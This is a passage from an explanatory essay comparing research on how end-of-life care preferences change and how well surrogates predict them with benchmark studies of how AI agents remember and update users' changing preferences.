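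*Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients* (Malhotra, Hu and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 200 patients with advanced symptoms from a trial in Singapore, all of whom had given at least two interviews. Researchers interviewed patients every four months for up to two years, and 64% changed their preferred type of care at least once, some toward aggressive treatment and others away from it. If every patient had completed all seven possible interviews, a 16% chance of switching in each interval would have produced that 64%. Patients who had fewer interviews had fewer chances to switch, so the real rate per interval was probably higher. Even so, the rates in Singapore and Granada are much closer than 64% and 14%.

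The same people's preferences can look stable or unstable depending on the question. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (Etkind, Lovell and colleagues, 2020) studied 82 frail people in south London who had recently been acutely ill. Their median age was 84. At the start and after 12 and 24 weeks, they rated six aims of care from 0 to 4: extending life, improving its quality, staying independent, being comfortable, supporting those close to them and staying out of hospital. They also picked the most important one.

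The ratings were fairly steady. For each aim except extending life, between 80% and 86% of participants never changed their rating by more than a point. For extending life, the figure was 61%. But 82% of those who answered more than once changed their choice of the most important aim. This isn't very surprising, because most of them rated five of the six aims as important every time. When several aims matter about equally, a person's top choice can change with a small change in circumstances, or with none at all.

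### Illness, bereavement and mood

Being in hospital seems to change preferences for a while. Researchers interviewed 401 people over 65 three times, a year apart, asking whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in four scenarios of serious illness. During the study, 88 of them spent more than 48 hours in hospital and gave an extra interview about two weeks after going home. They wanted less treatment than before their stay, and the drop was larger for CPR and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments. By the next annual interview, several months later, their preferences had returned almost to where they started.

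This pattern is hard to explain as random error, which wouldn't be expected to follow a hospital stay and then disappear. It also suggests why the Granada researchers found no effect of hospitalization. Their questionnaires were 18 months apart, so most people who had been in hospital would have had time to return to their earlier views. But it's unclear which answer a surrogate should prefer. Two weeks after discharge, patients know better what treatment is like, but they may also be exhausted. A form signed then could record a refusal that the person would later have withdrawn.

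Lasting illness has less consistent effects. Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preference. In the 2025 review, one study found that patients with poor well-being were less likely to change where they wanted to die, while another found them more likely to switch to preferring an institution.

The approach of death may matter more. Stegmann, Brandenbarg and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer*, asked 29 Dutch patients to score four goals from 0 to 100 in conversations with their family doctors over six months: extending life, maintaining independence, reducing pain and reducing other symptoms. Goals changed for 12 of the 14 patients who died within a year of their last conversation, compared with 4 of the other 15. The sample is tiny, and a 20-point move in any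 one score counted as a change. But the difference is large, and the medical records often show a plausible reason for the change. One woman lowered her score for extending life from 50 to 10 when she was in severe pain and a scan showed that her cancer had spread further.

Family events also affected some of these patients' preferences. One man raised his score for extending life from 30 to 80 after his mother turned 102, because he wanted to live that long too. Two others cared less about living longer after a close relative died. The death of a relative was also one of the few factors that affected preferences in Granada. Among the Dutch right-to-die members, it was the only life event that still predicted changes to a directive after the researchers accounted for other factors. Bereaved people may have just seen what a particular kind of death involves, or they may have lost someone they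 wanted to live for. If a record doesn't include the reason for a change, its reader can't tell which explanation applies.

Changes in preference are also associated with mood. Murali and colleagues describe one study in which patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift their goals from longer life to better quality of life. In another, distressed patients were more likely to change where they wanted to die, some to home and others to an institution. Mood may not have caused these changes, because bad news about an illness could cause both. If mood is the cause, the new preference may disappear when the mood lifts.

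### Learning the prognosis

Many patients state a preference while misunderstanding their illness. Half of the patients in Jabbarian's study did not describe themselves as terminally ill, although their doctors expected them to die within six months. Of these, 29% changed their stated preference in the first month, compared with about 13% of those who knew they were terminally ill. In Singapore, patients who understood their prognosis had about half the odds of preferring aggressive care. Patients who had discussed their wishes with a surrogate had higher odds of changing their preference away from aggressive care.

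A patient who learns that her cancer is incurable may choose differently without any change in her values. She wanted treatment because she expected it to give her years, and now she knows it will give her weeks. Her earlier preference was sincere but depended on a false belief. A surrogate can handle this kind of change more easily than most if the record includes what the patient believed at the time. A daughter, for example, could ask whether her mother thought ventilators were only for people who would never come off them.

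### Misjudging life with a disability

Some preferences in directives concern conditions the person has never experienced. People tend to assume that their current preferences will persist when circumstances change, which psychologists call projection bias. A healthy woman who imagines being paralyzed may think mostly about what she would lose and overlook how she might adapt.

Lockhart and colleagues asked older adults to rate various conditions as better or worse than death, then asked again at a later interview. For coma, inability to reason or remember, inability to communicate, and chronic uncontrolled pain, a quarter to a third of those who first answered "worse than death" later answered "better". If a mother who can no longer communicate once called that condition worse than death, her daughter would have some reason to doubt that she would still say so.

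She shouldn't doubt it too much, though, because at least two thirds of people gave the same answer again. Some of the change is also probably a statistical effect, since researchers who select people for giving an extreme answer should expect some of them to give a milder one next time. The result shows that these judgments are unsteady, but not that the people had adapted to anything.

Somewhat more direct evidence of adaptation comes from a study described in The Hospitalist's *Uncertain Prognosis* (2006). With each month they took part, patients became more willing to accept a treatment that would leave them with a mild or severe disability. Those with living wills were more likely to prefer death to disability, but preferences could change. So the people most likely to have left written instructions may also be those whose instructions depend most on predicting what living with a disability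 is like.

*Relating to the end of life through advance care planning* reports that negative images of dementia often influenced what people wanted for their future care. Participants expected the end of life with dementia to be dehumanizing, and several who already had the diagnosis described their future selves as helpless and insignificant. People with advanced dementia may not experience their lives that way. Relatives often struggled to choose between the earlier plan and what the person seemed to want now.

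Not every refusal of life with a disability is a mistake. Some people adapt less than others, and someone can know that she would adapt and still not want that life. But a refusal is better evidence when the person has lived with the condition, or at least known somebody who has.

### Misremembering earlier choices

People can't always report whether they have changed their minds, because they may not remember what they said before. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025), a review of 40 studies, warns that false memories of previous preferences are surprisingly common. Someone who wrongly remembers always having held her current view will tell a researcher that it hasn't changed. This may help explain why almost everyone in the Dutch study reported stable preferences.

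People also gradually forget what they were asked. Researchers gave 36 psychology students six medical scenarios and tested their recall immediately and a month later. After a month, the students recalled less correctly and more incorrectly, and they filled gaps with details that fitted what they already knew about illness. A patient may likewise remember refusing "machines" but forget that the form described a hopeless case.

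People are also bad at predicting whether their preferences will change. Some of the frail Londoners told interviewers they expected their preferences to stay the same, then gave different answers on the questionnaires. Others expected their preferences to change, but they didn't.

Asking "Do you still agree with your directive?" is therefore a weak check if the person answers from memory. A better check would be to ask the original question again, in the same words, and then show her both answers. If they differ, she can say whether she has changed her mind, misunderstood the question one of the times, or doesn't much care. An AI agent could do the same with a stored preference, provided it had kept the user's own words as well as a summary.

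### Which preferences hold best

Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences to refuse treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it. *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative*, which describes a study of patients with advanced cancer, similarly claims that people are far more likely to move from aggressive treatment toward comfort than the other way. If that is right, surrogates can rely more on an old refusal than on an old request.

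But newer studies don't fit well with the idea that refusals of treatment are more stable than requests for it. In Jabbarian's study, preferences shifted in both directions at similar rates, and patients who first chose comfort changed about as often as those who first chose longer life. Malhotra and colleagues also found changes in both directions. In one study in the 2025 review, patients who first wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals. Refusals are probably more stable in some groups, but the pattern seems too unreliable to use as a general rule.

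Clear preferences last longer than vague ones. In another study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, people with no clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. From their interviews, Etkind and colleagues concluded that preferences were steadier when they fitted a person's deeper values, served a long-term goal or had family support. Experience of care, good or bad, also made preferences steadier. One woman who had hated being in hospital continued to want to avoid it. Preferences tied to a particular context were more likely to change.

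The 2014 review found that preferences were more stable among people who had done advance care planning, but the 2025 review did not. Three randomized trials found no significant effect of planning on whether preferences changed, and a fourth found no difference between two kinds of planning. In the comparison across studies, those with planning between assessments had 20 points more change, although the confidence interval just included zero. Since people with firm views are more likely to plan, a completed directive may be a sign of a stable preference without having made it stable.

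Murali and colleagues found no difference between how often patients changed their broad goals and how often they changed their choices about particular treatments. In one trial, changes in patients' goals went together with changes in whether they wanted an implanted heart pump. Many clinicians hope that goals will last longer than treatment choices, which would let a surrogate apply them to whatever decision came up. However, few researchers have studied goals. Of the 48 preference measurements in Robinson and colleagues' review, 26 concerned specific treatments and only four concerned general goals of care.

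The London results suggest that both sides are partly right. Frail people's goals were stable in the sense that they kept caring about comfort, independence and their families over six months. But which of these they put first changed, and a doctor deciding whether to send someone to hospital needs to know that. Similarly, the man in Lisbon will probably care about both money and sleep for the rest of his life, but an agent that recorded only this couldn't tell which flight to book.

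### Whether anyone can predict who will change

Nobody has found a good way to predict whose preferences will change. In the 2025 review, neither age nor gender was associated with change in any of the studies that examined them, and results for ethnicity and education were mixed. Jabbarian and colleagues tested age, education, sex, race, marital status, insurance, type of cancer, current treatment, quality of life and initial preference, and none predicted who would switch in the first month. Only patients' descriptions of their own health did, and that result barely reached statistical significance.

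The earlier answer still strongly predicts the later one. In the same study, patients who first preferred longer life had almost 18 times the odds of preferring it a month later, compared with those who first preferred comfort. An old preference can be good evidence of what a person wants now, even when no one knows whether she is among the minority who have changed.

Times when a preference deserves another look are easier to identify. They include a hospital stay, a bereavement, news about the prognosis and the last year of life, although doctors often recognize that last year only afterward. The mother's stroke was one of these times, but it also left her unable to answer. If she completed her form just after an earlier hospital stay or her husband's death, her daughter has a specific reason to question it. Otherwise, the mother would more likely than not repeat her two-year-old refusal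 if someone asked her the same question, but that question was never about a few days on a ventilator.

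## How AI agents store and update preferences

A living will can go wrong at any point between the patient's signature and the doctor's order, for example if the form is left at home. A preference in an agent's memory also goes through several steps before it affects an action. Software carries out all of these steps, usually with nobody watching. The agent can miss a preference, record it incorrectly, keep an outdated one beside it, or fail to look it up.

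### One preference, from remark to order

Suppose a woman has ordered dinner through her agent twice a week for three years, and many of those dinners contained pork. In October, while ordering noodles, she mentions that she has stopped eating pork. In December she asks the agent to order her a hotpot.

The first step is extraction, in which the agent has to notice a user's remark and recognize it as a lasting preference rather than a mood. Often there is no remark, and the agent has to infer the preference from behavior, such as six weeks of chicken orders. Behavior can mislead. If a user who stopped eating pork orders pork dumplings for a visiting friend, the agent shouldn't conclude that she eats pork again.

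The agent could then store what it learned as her exact words, a short fact such as "doesn't eat pork", or a line in a longer profile. The short fact omits her reason, so the agent couldn't tell whether she was following a religious rule or a pregnancy diet that will end in the spring.

The memory already contains her love of pork-trotter hotpot, so the agent also has to update it. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. If the agent overwrites or deletes the old entry, it can no longer tell a taste that changed from one the user merely asked it to stop using. If it keeps both entries, they contradict each other and nothing marks which is current.

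In December, the agent has to retrieve the October remark even though the new request doesn't mention pork. Finally, it has to use the preference. Leaving out the sliced pork is easy, but the agent also needs to check whether the broth contains pork bones.

### Full history, fragments or a summary

The simplest design stores everything and gives the model the full history with each request. The history then includes the October remark, but as one sentence among about 300 dinner orders, and the model may give the orders more weight. Reading the full history also takes more computation. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta and two American universities, found that GPT-5.5 read an average of about 417,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per request with the full history and about 5,000 with a summary. Models also tended to be less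 accurate when the relevant evidence first appeared in the middle of the history than when it was very recent or very old.

A second design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), splits the history into fragments and gives the model only a few of them. Software converts each fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and fetches the fragments whose embeddings are closest to the request's. But the most similar fragment may be out of date. A request for hotpot resembles the woman's old hotpot orders, many of which contained pork. She made her remark while ordering noodles, so it may rank too low for the software to fetch it.

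In the third design, a model keeps a summary or file about the user and rewrites it as new activity comes in. It can replace "loves pork" with "no pork since October", and the agent sees that line whatever the woman asks for. But any rewrite can lose information. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines in its summary at each update. When they limited the summary to about 4,000 tokens, 83% of the facts survived in some form. That figure was 63% with half the space and 91% with twice the space.

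If "no pork" is lost, an agent that reads only the summary has no other way to learn that preference. A careless rewrite could also change "no pork" to "vegetarian", and the woman would have trouble working out why her agent had stopped offering her chicken.

### Changing tastes in VitaBench 2.0

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) compared all three designs on practical tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. The group behind it included researchers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The benchmark has 56 constructed users with over 2,000 preferences by the paper's main count, although the figure in an appendix is over 1,000. Between tasks, users gain, drop and change preferences.

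The agents have to infer users' preferences from conversations and from records of browsing, searching and buying. An average user's history covers more than four years and about 2,100 events. Roughly a fifth of the behavior is deliberately misleading, such as purchases for other people and interests that soon pass. Some changes in preference leave no direct evidence. For example, a preference connected with pregnancy may lapse without the user saying so.

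Each agent attempted every task four times, and an attempt succeeded only if it met all the task's criteria. The table gives the average success rate for four of the models.

| Model | Full history | Edited summary | Retrieved fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 45% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 42% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 38% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 23% | 21% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that most models do worse with a memory than with the full history. Their results for summaries don't quite support this, since 14 of the 27 configurations they tested did better with the summary. Some models count as two configurations because they were run with and without extended reasoning. The summary mostly helped weaker models. It improved 13 of the 18 configurations that scored below 40% with the full history, but only one of the nine that scored above 40%, by less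 than half a point. Weak models probably gain more from having less to read than they lose from missing details.

Agents usually had a lower average with retrieved fragments than with the summary, but they were more consistent. In 25 of the 27 configurations, agents succeeded on all four attempts at a larger share of tasks with fragments than with the summary. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 30% of tasks with fragments and 26% with the summary. Consistency matters about as much as the average for an agent that spends someone's money.

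Old preferences can crowd out new ones, as happened with one user, a 26-year-old official in Jinzhou, China. In March she switched from spicy food to light Cantonese cooking. By June, her summary recorded the switch, but the retrieval system's top-ranked fragments were hotpot and noodle orders from the previous year. Later she stopped eating pork. In December the summary described her as a meat eater who excludes pork, but the retrieved fragments included old orders for pork-trotter hotpot and omitted the change.

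The pork error did no harm because the December task was to buy scissors, but an earlier retrieval failure did affect a purchase. In September she asked for a Cantonese dessert, and the system retrieved her love of durian but not her rule about ordering only from shops rated 4.3 or higher. The agent bought a durian dessert from a shop rated 4.0 without checking the rating. Her request didn't mention ratings, so a search for similar text was unlikely to find the rule.

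Across this user's 20 tasks, the summary scored 18 points higher than the fragments. But Chen and colleagues chose her to illustrate the difference, and the average gap is much smaller for most models.

Better memory would fix only some of the failures. When the researchers told the models the correct preferences, the average score rose from 46% to 51% for Claude models and from 44% to 53% for DeepSeek models. Agents often chose a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user.

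Agents did even worse when the right choice depended on something they had to find out. In one task, a user who drinks strong coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee before a meeting, without saying when the meeting is. The agent has to remember the preference and realize that it needs to ask when the meeting is. Claude models averaged 27% on such tasks.

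### Learning how a user wants help

Users also have preferences about how the agent behaves, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before sending an email. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn these preferences. Their benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users modeled on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. They changed names and places so that a model couldn't get the answers from knowing the shows.

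Each user has 14 interaction preferences, each with one setting for work and one for personal life. The two settings can differ, so a user may let the agent act alone at work but want to approve any message to family. Over four simulated months, each user goes through 99 sessions with the agent. In five of these, the user changes one setting because of something the agent did.

The users never state a setting outright. They complain, correct the agent or let something pass, and the agent has to infer the setting from that. In the final test, it chooses a setting for each preference in each context. Li and colleagues ran this experiment with four language models and several kinds of memory. Mem0 and MemOS, two existing memory systems, extract or organize information from conversations and then search it. The table averages the results over the four models.

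| Memory | Correct setting | Correct at work and at home, where the two differ | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 22% | 11% |
| Retrieved messages | 50% | 21% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 50% | 22% | 14% |
| MemOS | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Edited file | 59% | 14% | 25% |
| Agent told the correct setting | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Random choice would get 45% of the settings right, so the three retrieval systems barely improved on the agents' default behavior. The edited file helped, but an agent using it still got about 40% of the settings wrong.

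The last column counts a change only if the agent chose correctly both before and after it. An agent that always used the same setting would score zero, so even an agent that scored 11% must have varied its choices. The edited file more than doubled that score. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because only 20 settings changed across the four users. The measure also doesn't distinguish an agent that missed a change from one that never learned the original preference.

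Three of the systems seem to have failed mainly because of retrieval. Li and colleagues examined samples of the information the agents had when they chose. The retrieval systems had supplied an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the edited file. The retrieval systems mostly returned facts about earlier tasks, such as what the agent had done and with whom.

In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent. All three retrieval systems had stored the objection, but none returned it when the agent next had to decide whether to contact her unprompted. One returned the earlier reminder without the complaint. The agent wrongly chose to contact her.

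The edited file had the opposite problem. It kept preferences in view but often lost their context. In a personal session, one user asked the agent to handle one task at a time, and the file recorded this as a general rule. At work, the same user wanted several topics organized into a single reply, but agents built on three of the four models followed the one-task rule in every test. This resembles applying the Lisbon traveler's request for cheap fares to a trip his employer is paying for.

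When a user's work and personal settings differed, agents with the edited file applied a setting from one context in the other 27% of the time, compared with 6% for agents without memory. This increase probably isn't due to chance, but the file's lower score in the middle column of the table could be.

When the researchers told agents the setting, the agents almost always chose it correctly but didn't always follow it. One agent chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section giving three reasons for its choice of day. For the five settings that agents found hardest to carry out, telling them the setting raised correct choices from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that followed the setting well rose only from 24% to 59%.

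### When an old preference has expired

An agent may act on expired preferences if it updates too slowly, or discard good ones if it updates too quickly. The right speed depends partly on how often preferences change. Jiang and colleagues studied this using social media engagement records. Their data covered 200 synthetic users, created by pooling and resampling real people's activity, with over a million events across 30 days.

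Researchers identified 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in a category of content. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the category. Interest faded in 13% and was newly growing in 8%, while about 1% were short bursts. An agent that assumed old interests still held would usually be right, at least within a month. But these figures measure attention, not stated preferences. For example, someone may stop watching cooking videos because she has learned to cook. So we can't compare the figures with the rates of change in medical studies.

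Jiang and colleagues also tested whether agents would stop using an interest once it had expired, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 26% of cases with an edited summary and 51% with Mem0. Coding agents that searched the user's files themselves relied on it in 37% to 40% of cases. A search can find a relevant fact without showing that it no longer holds.

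The edited summary did better here, but its effect on whether models brought up personal information when they shouldn't varied by model. On tests of restraint, GPT-5.5's score fell from 75% with the full history to 71% with a summary, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 57% to 70%.

### Recording whether a preference still holds

Lu and colleagues propose a memory in which each record contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it is active, replaced by a later preference or withdrawn. In their example, the memory keeps the details of an instruction to use oat milk for one delivery, but the instruction doesn't affect later orders. The woman's love of pork hotpot could likewise stay in memory, marked as replaced in October.

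This resembles a record that would help a surrogate. The evidence shows whether a preference was firmly stated or guessed from one purchase, and the scope could prevent the errors seen with the edited file in MemPABench. The record has no separate place for the user's reason, though, so an agent might be able to tell that she gave up pork but not whether she was likely to start again.

HabitusMem trains a small language model to write these records from the raw history each time a request comes in. On PersonaMem-v2, an earlier benchmark that tests agents with multiple-choice questions, one agent answered 54% correctly with HabitusMem, 49% with the best competing memory system, and 57% with the full history. HabitusMem also had the highest average among the memory systems that Lu and colleagues tried on VitaBench 2.0. They used a different model to play the users and grade the results, so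 their VitaBench scores aren't comparable with the ones Chen and colleagues reported.

The labels for evidence, scope and status explain only a little of this improvement. When the researchers trained a version that wrote plain bullet points, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell by 1.3 points with one agent and 1.9 with another. On VitaBench the labels made no clear difference, and one agent succeeded on all four attempts in 17% of tasks without them and 13% with them.

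Showing the trained writer the user's current request mattered much more, since accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell by about 14 points without it. A model given the woman's request for hotpot can search her history for anything relevant to hotpot. A model that writes a general profile in advance has to predict which details she will need.

PersonaMem-v2 may also be a weak test of whether the labels help with changing preferences. HabitusMem read only the beginning of each history, typically less than a quarter of it, so it couldn't have recorded that a user withdrew a preference near the end. When Lu and colleagues gave it mostly recent material, accuracy fell by about three points with one agent, so late changes presumably don't decide many of the answers. They would matter more in an agent that someone has used for years.

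### Scripted users and newer models

These benchmarks can grade an agent because their designers decided what each user wants. Chen and colleagues wrote their users' preferences by hand. In MemPABench, Gemini 3.8 Flash simulated the users and scored the agents' behavior. Even PersonaMem-v3, which starts from real activity, used GPT-5.5 to create the users' personalities and conversations.

Most preference changes in these benchmarks are real because somebody scripted them. VitaBench includes some passing interests, but its designers know which ones are passing. Real users' answers also vary at random, which makes it harder to grade an agent's updates. An agent that does well on scripted changes might update too readily with real people.

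The scores also count minor and serious errors equally. In VitaBench, an agent fails the task if it buys dessert from a shop with a slightly low rating, just as it would if it served pork to someone who doesn't eat it. A user would probably forgive the first error but might stop using the agent after the second. An agent with a 50% success rate therefore wouldn't necessarily upset users half the time, and one with a much higher rate could still make a few serious mistakes.

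Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model in the VitaBench comparison, but Li and colleagues later used Claude Opus 5.5 to check their MemPABench transcripts. VitaBench scores rose between the oldest and newest models, from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50% for Opus 4.6 with the full history. In MemPABench, however, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest general intelligence score of the three models with a published score and the lowest average accuracy across the memory systems.

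This may be partly because of which model wrote the notes. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote all the edited files in MemPABench, so GPT-5.6 Sol was reading a weaker model's account of the user. Jiang and colleagues swapped two models' summaries and found that the writer can matter. GPT-5.5 showed less restraint with personal information when it used Gemini 3.5 Flash's summaries, while Gemini showed more restraint with GPT-5.5's.

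## How accurately relatives predict a patient's choices

The daughter's best evidence is a two-year-old form that doesn't mention pneumonia. To use substituted judgment, she has to predict what her mother would say about a few days on a ventilator. Relatives are given this job partly because they usually know the patient best. Researchers have tested such predictions by measuring surrogate accuracy, the share of choices in which a surrogate's prediction matches the patient's own answer.

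### The paired-scenario experiment

Researchers test surrogates' predictions by recruiting patients who can still make their own decisions, since a patient in a coma can't say whether her surrogate guessed right. Each patient reads descriptions of situations in which she couldn't speak for herself and says which treatments she would want. Her surrogate separately reads the same descriptions and predicts her answers. The researchers then count how many predictions match.

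*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's treatment preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

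Over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), a follow-up by the same researchers, quotes one of these scenarios. A stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. The question is whether the staff should try to revive her if her heart stops.

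Patients expect their surrogates to be right much more than 68% of the time. *Substituted judgment* (1991) asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want CPR in their current health and with progressive dementia, and asked their relatives and doctors to predict the answers. Patients expected accurate predictions from their relatives in 87% of cases and from their doctors in 90%. Actual agreement ranged from 59% to 88%. Only 16% of the patients had ever discussed resuscitation with the relative, and 7% with the doctor. The patients' slightly greater faith in doctors also looks misplaced, since Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors predicted less accurately than relatives.

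Other reviews report similar results. *Family decision making at end of life*, which covers 51 studies, describes surrogates' accuracy as low to moderate, and higher in extreme scenarios and when people had to pick one answer. *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* (Spalding, 2021) is a critical review of the same subject. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71%. About half the results fell between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%. The median is only a rough guide because it combines predictions about CPR, nursing homes and personal values.

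Clayton and colleagues also looked for research on whether 71% is high or low, and found none.

### Why 68% needs a baseline

Suppose 80% of patients would refuse a feeding tube in a permanent coma. A stranger who always predicts refusal will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about them. A relative who scores 68% on the same question does worse than the stranger. But if patients were evenly split, the stranger would score 50%, and a relative's 68% would be evidence of some knowledge of what patients want.

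Cohen's kappa is a statistic that adjusts for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect if the surrogate's answers had no connection with the patient's:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If patients and surrogates each accept treatment half the time, by chance they will both accept in 25% of cases and both refuse in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. With 68% observed agreement, kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.36. If each accepts treatment 70% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, and the same 68% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.24.

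| Share of cases in which each accepts treatment | Chance agreement | Kappa at 68% agreement | Score from always predicting acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.36 | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 0.24 | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 0 | 80% |

Researchers often label a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair". In the 1991 study, no kappa exceeded 0.3, although agreement reached 88%.

Stroke decisions show how much the baseline matters. For *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues interviewed 200 patients who were in a Michigan emergency department for reasons other than stroke, and the person each chose as a surrogate. They presented four choices, each between the clot-dissolving drug tPA and an alternative. The baseline in the table is the score for always giving the more common answer, based on their counts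 of patients' choices.

| Choice | Patient and surrogate agreed | Always giving the more common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| tPA or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| tPA or a trial that assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

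The surrogates' predictions were less accurate than the constant guess every time. Yet their average certainty that the patient had chosen the same option ranged from 7.5 to 8.4 out of 10. Some surrogates may have given their own preferences instead of predicting the patient's, since the interviewers read them the same questions in the same words.

Bryant and colleagues think kappa is too harsh here. When almost everybody gives the same answer, kappa can be close to zero even though agreement is close to 100%, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. They prefer a different statistic, on which the first choice scores 0.96. They have a point, because a surrogate who accepts tPA will nearly always give the patient what she wants. But five of the 200 patients would have refused it, and the surrogates identified one of them. Of the 19 who wanted the clot removed, the surrogates identified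 two. People with unusual wishes, such as a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse blood, have the most to lose from a surrogate who doesn't know them, but they are too few to change an average much.

An accuracy score for an AI agent needs the same check. An agent might correctly predict 90% of the time whether users want a direct flight. If 90% of travelers want one, the agent could get that score by predicting a direct flight for everyone, without using any information about the individual user.

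### Relatives against the most common choice

*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) compared relatives' predictions with the simple rule of predicting whatever most patients wanted. In the study, 401 outpatients aged 65 or over stated their preferences for four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios, and each patient's chosen surrogate predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 74% of the time and the simple rule 75%.

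In a 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule drawn from surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she would refuse it otherwise. It was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates given the same scenarios were right in 78.4%.

This was a fairly easy test for both the relatives and the rule. The rule made no prediction for many of the published scenarios, so the researchers left those out, and the rest tended to involve familiar conditions and treatments such as comas and CPR. Where a scenario gave no odds of recovery, they had the rule predict that the patient would accept treatment if the description sounded hopeful and refuse it if it didn't. For the woman with pneumonia, the rule would predict, without anyone reading her form, that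 she wants the ventilator if her doctors see even a small chance of her speaking and understanding again.

Even when relatives and a rule are equally accurate, they may be wrong about different patients, so relatives may still know something that the rule misses. A surrogate who knew what most patients choose, and departed from it only for a good reason, might then do better than either. Shalowitz and colleagues expected a rule to predict better still if it also used facts about the patient, such as age or religion.

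### When surrogates predict their own wishes

Years of living with someone don't give relatives more of an advantage, perhaps partly because they assume the patient wants what they want. Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, tested this with 60 college students predicting a parent's choices and with 361 elderly outpatients and their chosen surrogates. The surrogates also said what they would want for themselves. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's, and most of their errors came from wrongly assuming that the two matched.

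Projection can still be reasonable. Suppose the mother and daughter would make the same choice in 70% of cases. If the daughter always predicts her own choice, she will be right 70% of the time. Sometimes predicting the opposite will improve her score only if she is right in more than half of those cases, which is hard when they disagree in only 30% of cases overall. Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates who projected were right more often than those who predicted the opposite of their own wishes.

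Some of the resemblance between a surrogate's own wishes and her predictions may not be projection. Relatives often share a religion, an income and memories of the same grandmother's death, which could shape both the surrogate's wishes and her honest view of the patient's. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, suggest that predictions may rest more on this shared background than on knowledge of the particular patient. To test whether relatives understand a person's whole outlook better than her view of a single treatment, they had 90 pairs of relatives rank 47 statements about the end of life, and found these predictions inadequate too.

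A doctor could therefore ask the daughter what she would choose for herself, and then what she has seen or heard that suggests her mother would choose differently. If she can't think of anything, her prediction may be little more than her own preference.

When the agents in MemPABench had no memory of the user, they fell back on default behavior, much as a relative might project their own wishes onto a patient.

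### Whether directives and conversations help

Surrogates might predict a patient's choices better if they read the patient's directive or discussed it with the patient. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested both approaches in a randomized trial with 401 pairs of patients and surrogates. Most of the surrogates were spouses (62%) or children (29%). In the control group, surrogates predicted the patient's choices without seeing a directive. In the other four groups, they first read one that the patient had completed, which either covered specific scenarios or described the patient's values. In two of these groups, the surrogates also discussed the directive with the patient.

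None of the four versions significantly improved surrogates' accuracy in any scenario or for any treatment. This counts against living wills because the trial removed most of the usual obstacles. Every patient in those groups had completed a form, and every surrogate had just read it.

When the patient had no directive before the trial, discussion made surrogates feel that they understood the patient better and made the pairs more comfortable. That might be worthwhile in itself, but it also means that a surrogate can become more confident after a good discussion without predicting the patient's choices more accurately.

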